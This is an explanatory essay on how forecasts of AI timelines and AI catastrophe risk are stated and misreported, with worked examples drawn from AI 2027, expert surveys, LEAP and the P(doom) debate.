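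The November update inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that something in the model was wrong and listed possible causes. But the 1.7 figure is uncertain, because it comes from METR's central estimate that progress had doubled in speed and its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.7, and doing the same with the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives about 1.2 and 2.4. One version of the model keeps only the simulations that match 1.7 and gives a median of February 2027, so that date does not reflect the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them also rely on data from Anthropic, so some of their agreement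 comes from shared data.

The same update gives a "35-65% chance" that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a range needs an explanation, because it could mean that the six authors' answers ran from 35% to 65% or that each of them was unsure within that range. Words can be ambiguous too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is likely and puts the probability at "under 50%", though not far under. If the authors meant 55% and Mowshowitz meant 45%, they hardly disagree, but readers can't tell that from the wording.

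Mowshowitz also lists six things that people may mean by "timelines", from the arrival of the first system with a given ability to the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a forecast for one doesn't apply to the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Project assumes that such automation quickly leads to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect slower progress usually dispute that step, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. Giving the step its own probability would let both sides see where they differ.

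### Scenarios

The AI Futures Project first became widely known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress that many readers took for a firm prediction. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague claims in such a story are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even when each is unlikely. If a story contains ten details, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of being true.

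Detail makes a scenario easy to check. By August 2026, the group estimated that real progress had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that continuing at 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027. A scenario therefore works well as a supplement to a distribution. It should open with the probability of its main events and say whether the author considers it typical or unusually fast. A second, slower scenario would help readers remember that the first is only one possibility.

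### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) wants analysts to look beyond probability altogether. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic, and that a single probability mixes what the evidence supports with what nobody knows.

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

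- Belief, the share of the sides that you know have a star, is 1/6, or 17%.
- Probability, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3, or 33%.
- Plausibility, the share that could have a star, is 4/6, or 67%.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two experts who both give catastrophe a 25% chance can then mean very different things:

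| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row believes she knows everything relevant, and three quarters of her evidence suggests safety. The other expert has almost no evidence either way. Policymakers would want to know which expert they were listening to, since research could change the second one's mind far more. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The two extra questions take almost no effort and seem worth asking whatever one thinks of the mathematics.

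The mathematics has several problems, some of which Lohn admits, and one is how to combine experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and plausibility is 100%. If the remainders represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. An analyst who misreads what the experts meant could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. When the experts have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a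 method closer to averaging.

The conversion to a probability is also unreliable when ignorance is high. In the lower row of the table, the 25% depends only on the ratio of 0.001 to 0.003, so the 99.6% assigned to ignorance has no effect. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. For the die, an even split gives 1/6 + 1/4, or 42%, instead of 33%.

### Whether a decision needs a probability

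A follower of Bayesian decision theory, who chooses the action with the best expected result, would reply that someone still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents a $4 million loss if the die shows a star. It is worth buying if the probability of a star is above 25%. Belief is 17% and plausibility is 67%, so the two figures don't determine whether to buy it.

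Lohn's terms can guide a decision only with an extra rule. A cautious developer could act on plausibility alone and buy the safeguard. But when ignorance is nearly total, almost every imaginable disaster has a plausibility near 100%, and nobody can afford safeguards against them all. Another rule takes a weighted average of belief and plausibility. Here, any weight above one sixth on plausibility raises the average above 25%, which favours buying. A Bayesian will point out that this average is used just as a probability would be, so choosing the weight is an indirect way of choosing the probability.

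That reply is convincing for the decision itself, but the extra figures still help in deciding whether to look for more evidence first. The developer would benefit from seeing a hidden side of the die, while an expert with no ignorance has no hidden sides left to see. A Bayesian can also express this difference by stating how far the probability might move. Forecasters can later score that statement more easily than a belief of 0.1% with a plausibility of 99.7%, which fits any outcome. For AI risk reports, a probability with a plain account of the evidence on each side therefore seems better than a triplet.

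### One forecast, written badly and well

Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder had a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. A careless writer might report it like this:

> A leading forecaster predicts that AI will replace software engineers by 2030.

"Will" turns an even chance into a certainty. The range has disappeared, along with the date of the forecast and its main assumption. The event has changed as well, since Lifland was forecasting what one company would prefer, not the end of a profession. A better version might read:

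In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. An automated coder is an AI system that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland based it on a model and shifted the dates later in case the model is wrong. Two co-authors gave medians of November 2027 and January 2029. In November 2026, all three forecast that AI would probably reach a harder milestone in 2027, so these earlier forecasts are out of date.

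A writer with room for only one sentence could say, "In August 2026, Eli Lifland saw an even chance that AI could take over coding at a leading company by 2030, but thought it could come as early as 2027 or after 2070." This leaves out the assumption and the exact definition, but still shows how wide the range is.

A developer whose safeguards will be ready at the end of 2028 needs to know the chance that the automated coder arrives before then. Spreading the 40% between June 2027 and January 2030 evenly over those months gives a chance of about a third. Lifland's answer might differ, so the developer should ask him directly for the probability by the end of 2028.

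## How readers mistake rough estimates for precise predictions

The careless sentence about Lifland is invented, but journalists, campaigners and sometimes forecasters have published many like it. Most of them repeat a correct number but leave out the words that explain what kind of number it is.

### Six common misreadings

| What the forecaster gave | How readers take it |
|---|---|
| An even chance of an event by 2030 (a median) | The event will happen in 2030 |
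| A detailed story set in 2027 | A firm prediction for 2027 |
| The median answer in a survey | A measured risk |
| A date or probability that holds only under some condition | A forecast of what will happen |
| A new date after new evidence | An admission that the old forecast failed |
| A probability for a narrowly defined event | A probability for something much broader |

*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, from the trade publication IDM, illustrates the third row. It reports that an earlier tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure was the median among AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A quarter of those experts gave 0.25% or less, another quarter gave 12% or more, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Specialists also make mistakes in presenting forecasts, as when the Forecasting Research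 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented expected vote shares as probabilities.

A narrow definition can mislead readers in either direction. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many readers would think this order qualified, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released both models.

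Readers who forget a forecast's deadline can miss what the forecasters agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that over the next 1,000 years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Both groups also thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and a large part of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. Anyone who remembers only the 0.12% will miss this and conclude that the sceptics consider AI safe.

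Lists of "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will lead to disaster, often don't specify the event or the deadline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction, and the list has no dates. Two people with identical beliefs could give 2% and 20% if one meant extinction by 2035 and the other meant any catastrophe at any time. Axios also quotes Hinton's warning that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

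### AI 2027 and its revisions

Readers of *AI 2027* made several of these errors. The scenario, published in April 2025, has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone in 2030. Its introduction calls it "one of many possible futures".

In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander asks whether the team really expected things to move so fast and answers, "Sort of no". Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

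However, the wording of *AI 2027* partly encouraged a firmer reading. *AI 2027* called itself a "best guess", said "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and described the pace of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". Only in November 2025, seven months after publishing the scenario with that year in its title, did its authors add a note explaining that 2027 was the mode and that their medians were later.

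In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* kept the caveat that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, then compared that guess with "the early 2030s" for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* wrongly called the most likely year a "central estimate". Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) distorted the forecast most, opening with the claim that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027", although humanity survives 2027 in both of the scenario's endings.

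AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two subtler errors. Reporters compared the old mode with the new model's output, which came from setting each input to its median. They also credited that output to Kokotajlo, although the project's website was displaying results based on Lifland's inputs. Together, these errors made the change look much larger than it was:

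| | Spring 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as Inc. reported it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |

Superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but neither author's median had moved by anything like seven years.

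Comparing a mode with a median can create an apparent delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's beliefs about the wait followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.5 years and a standard deviation *σ* of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. The mode is the median multiplied by e^(−*σ*²), which is 0.61 here. Her most likely date would be June 2027 and her median October 2028. A reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of 16 months.

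Forecast dates can also move later simply because time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, so her median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without it, the remaining nine years are equally likely and her median moves to the middle of 2031. She has learned only that the event did not happen in 2026, which she already thought was 90% likely.

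The January headlines were soon out of date. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder to a date more than a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update's subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Readers who had relaxed in January because the experts had "delayed" their forecast could have missed the blog post reversing much of that delay.

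Revisions are still informative. By the project's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. A forecaster whose median can move by decades in two years should give very wide ranges, and readers can fairly criticize narrow ones. But to decide whether the old forecast failed, they should check whether the outcome falls within its range.

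The project accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs. Correcting the errors afterward did little. In a comment below a repost of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an author wrote that the team had contacted every publication, and that the only one to reply denied any mistake. Forecasters probably have to prevent such errors by choosing one statistic, giving it with its range in the first paragraph, and using it in every update.

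### "Half of AI researchers"

In their widely shared March 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because we fail to control AI. The claim came from one question, with a median answer of 10%, in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

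Respondents to that question estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The talk mentioned only human extinction. Disempowerment could mean that people live on with no say over their future, and some respondents may have thought this much more likely than extinction.

"AI researchers" also covers many people who never answered. The survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of those AI Impacts contacted, and only about 160 of them answered this question, so half is about 80 people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention non-response bias as a serious criticism of the survey series. In principle, the bias could be large. If half of the 17% who responded gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among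 everyone contacted could be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%, depending on what the others think. The true bias is surely much smaller, but nobody knows its direction, since worried researchers may be keener to answer and busy ones less so.

Another group in the same survey estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment for any reason, and their median was 5%. This and the 10% median for failure to control AI can't both be right, because that failure is only one of the possible reasons. Different people answered the two questions, and people tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump between 5% and 10% when hardly anyone's view differs. For example, if 51 of 101 people answer 5% and the rest answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if one person switches from 5% to 10%.

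The larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, already familiar for its two very different dates for automation, shows the same pattern:

| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| From AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so "the average researcher's estimate" could refer to a median of 5% or a mean of 16%. Grace and colleagues handled this well by reporting a range in their summary. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Writers who say "half of AI researchers" report only the top of that range.

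The result is still alarming when stated carefully, because more than a third of the specialists who replied gave a one in ten chance to an outcome that bad. This is good evidence that worry is common in the field, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because publishing machine learning papers gives people no special practice at forecasting catastrophes.

### How bullish were the superforecasters?

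Forecasters can also disagree about a summary of their own forecasts. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fifth survey, in which respondents forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. In its blog post, the Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

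Good Judgment objected to "bullish". In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company compares the post with the full report:

| | Blog post | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Superforecasters expect AI to win by 2028 | The same |
| What a win would mean | "the significance of that achievement is debated" | Forecasters "qualitatively disagree" about it |
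| Why it might mean little | Not given | AI does well on data-rich questions but struggles with geopolitical judgment; the human scores date from 2024; AI systems get many attempts |

The last reason deserved more attention. One panelist wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 AI systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 5% chance of scoring ahead of them by luck. The chance that at least one scores ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster could therefore expect an early win without expecting any AI system to be better than the superforecasters.

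The Institute's post gave the dates accurately and mentioned the debate, but the complaint about its emphasis is fair. Most readers will take "bullish on automated forecasting" to mean that superforecasters expect AI to replace them, but the question was about a score on a benchmark that several of them distrusted.

But Good Judgment's account is also selective. It reports, without giving a count, that "many" of those who gave early dates thought a win would mean little. It also quotes a superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, which is a different objection from saying that AI might win by luck. And it describes superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" on market questions because their score was 0.40 and the best AI system's was 0.59, with lower being better. The AI score was 48% higher, but the same gap could be described as the superforecasters'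 score being 32% lower. Within five months, an AI system had passed the superforecasters on those questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's phrase for that July result, "statistically indistinguishable", is also easy to misread. It means that the data did not show a clear difference. There may be no difference, or there may be too few data to reveal one. For the leading system, the one-sided *p*-value was 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. The other named systems had values of 0.14 to 0.16, so the evidence that they match the superforecasters is weaker, though none of the differences is statistically significant.

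The Institute gave these figures in a footnote and listed its caveats in the post. Good Judgment complained that the caveats came so far down the thread on X that most casual readers would miss them. The Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which should settle more than further debate about wording.

### Whether precise numbers impress people

Readers may mistake a rough estimate for a precise prediction partly because an exact figure looks like the result of a measurement. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people read an estimate in finer units as more precise and expected the true value to lie closer to it. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was being cooperative. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people also treat a precise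 number as a sign that its source is confident.

If this applies to AI risk, AIRO's estimate of 12.3% for 2100 will sound more authoritative than "about one in eight", even though the figure is the median answer of four language models. The decimal place is useful to almost no one except people tracking weekly changes.

The opposite worry is that readers will trust a forecaster less for admitting uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). One experiment used a national sample and another ran on the BBC News website. Some people read a plain figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, and others read the figure with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty,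 but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events across 11 studies. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. So a forecaster who confidently says "between 2% and 15%" will probably lose very little credibility.

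None of these experiments used forecasts about AI. A range for a country's migration figures is narrow and comes from an official count, while estimates of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand and come from opinion. Readers may dismiss the whole exercise when they see a range that wide, and in some cases they might be right to. Trusting a figure is also different from understanding how uncertain it is. A direct test of both would be cheap. Researchers could show random groups of readers "12.3%", "about 12%" or "about 12%, with experts ranging from 1% to 40%", and ask how far off they think the figure could be and whether they trust its source.

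### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

Even someone who reads these numbers correctly may doubt that they should inform policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accuracy. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

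They reject the past cases usually proposed as reference classes, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because none of them is informative about losing control of a superintelligent machine. They concede that every event is unique to some degree and that choosing a reference class always involves intuition. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. As a reader pointed out below the essay, uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Yet they call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which requires comparing the risk with and without restrictions, the kind of judgment they tell governments to ignore.

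The point that AI forecasts lack a theory is stronger. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin the climate. Forecasters have no comparable data or theory for AI. Breaking the problem into steps helps with cyberattacks, because there is data on some of the steps, but there is none on the steps that matter most for extinction.

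Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that nobody could ever detect from a track record that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, and so exaggerates every rare risk. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

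The huge numbers depend on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events and 99% of the events aren't rare. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and *ε*, where *ε* is 1%. On the logarithmic score, F's average advantage per question is about *ε*/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about *ε*/4. To be 95% sure that F comes out ahead, the number of questions must be about:

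1.645² × (*ε*/4) / (*ε*/4)² = 10.8/*ε*

That is roughly 1,100 questions. A similar calculation for the Brier score gives about 800. A simpler check needs only 300. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

Researchers can detect people who exaggerate rare risks if they ask about enough rare events. But they can't show that someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning is also good at estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this argument, which still holds, using the example of an excellent election forecaster who then predicts that aliens will land within a year.

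They also suspect that forecasters inflate their estimates, since forecasters score badly under the logarithmic rule if they gave almost no chance to an event that then happens. They think an uncertain forecaster should rationally report the higher end of her range. That isn't quite right, because under a proper score she maximizes her expected score by reporting the mean of her beliefs, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the mean is 0.37%. This is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't exaggerated, because it is her actual probability that the event will happen.

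Their political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster has to provide reasons as well as a number. Otherwise, they warn, experts turn vague fears into pseudo-precise figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears. One of their examples is Lina Khan's "optimistic" 15%. This seems right, and forecasters at the Institute partly agree. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it is very hard for a policymaker to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and that there is less evidence that such forecasts are useful than there is for, say, weather forecasts.

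In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) is more interested in why people exchange these numbers. He notes that the usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. He suspects that many predictions are really small talk, a bid for attention or a way to build a reputation. Some people who announce their P(doom) may have these motives, but that doesn't show whether their numbers are too high or too low.

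Harford's better objection is that even an accurate forecast may leave out what a decision needs. Planners at a mainframe company once made careful forecasts of world demand for computing power, measured in instructions per second. They didn't consider whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so a perfect forecast would not have saved them. Similarly, a minister who learns that the risk is 5% still doesn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape control. Harford sees some value in AIRO because it also covers smaller, observable disasters. The column gives AIRO's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%. AIRO has also published 6%, but it updates its estimate every week, so both figures may have been correct when copied.

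Karger's main reply to such critics is that officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. When legislators hold hearings on AI risk, they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large. Once experts have given numbers, someone can at least say that they are far more or far less worried, and why. Karger compares this with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expected inflation since the 1960s.

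The reply is correct that governments and developers still make a judgment when they leave out the number. But extinction forecasts are harder to check than inflation forecasts. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, so inflation forecasters find out when they are wrong, whereas stating a probability of extinction hardly makes it easier to check. Stating it does let other people challenge the reasoning, notice when the estimate changes and compare it with the same person's other estimates.

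How much the number matters depends on the policy. Let *C* be the cost of a policy, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *f* the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above:

*C*/(*fL*)

Suppose officials value the loss of a tenth of humanity at $1,000 trillion, or about $1.2 million a life, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $1 trillion, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters, so both groups should support the policy and officials don't need to decide which group is right. If the policy costs $5 trillion, the break-even probability rises to 5% and only the experts should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies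 that make sense across a range of estimates, which is good advice where such policies exist, but supporters of more expensive measures still have to argue about the probability.

Another reader of their essay pointed out that a forecast of what will happen already includes whatever people are likely to do about it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% risk if governments do nothing and a 1% risk if they act, and thinks they are 90% likely to act. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. An official who reads 1.9% as a reason to do nothing would raise the risk to 10%. Policymakers should therefore ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

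The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the definitions are meaningful. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, where the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was 96%. They agree with that forecast but don't think it means much for policy, because the question is about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

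### Questions to ask of a published estimate

One finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LEAP's ninth survey was that, in the experts' view, AI would account for about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk if the technology advances rapidly. It is easy to imagine the headline "AI is behind two-thirds of the risk to humanity, experts say". A reader could check it like this:

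| Question | Answer for this estimate |
|---|---|
| What exactly has to happen? | Over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years |
| By when? | 2100 |
| Under what condition? | AI progress is rapid up to 2030; if it is slow, the share is about 30% |
| Whose number is it? | The median expert's; the Institute calculated each person's share from two of their answers |
| A share of what? | A 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, of which AI accounts for 10 points |
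| What do the experts disagree about? | Among other things, whether AI will play a part in nearly every kind of catastrophe |
| When did they answer? | Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 |
| Can anyone check it soon? | No, but the same experts also forecast cybercrime losses for 2026 |

The fifth question matters most here, because readers can't infer the size of the risk from AI's share of it. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 0.3%, and from AI at 0.2%, also attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI. The disagreement in the sixth row affects the share directly. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a virus, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another to disease.

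The cybercrime forecasts offer only a partial check. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. If reported losses are close to either number, that would show that the experts understand one kind of harm fairly well over a few months, but it would be little evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

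A reporter with room for two sentences could write: "In mid-2026, AI experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The typical expert put the risk at 15% if AI advances rapidly this decade and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the risk if AI advances slowly."
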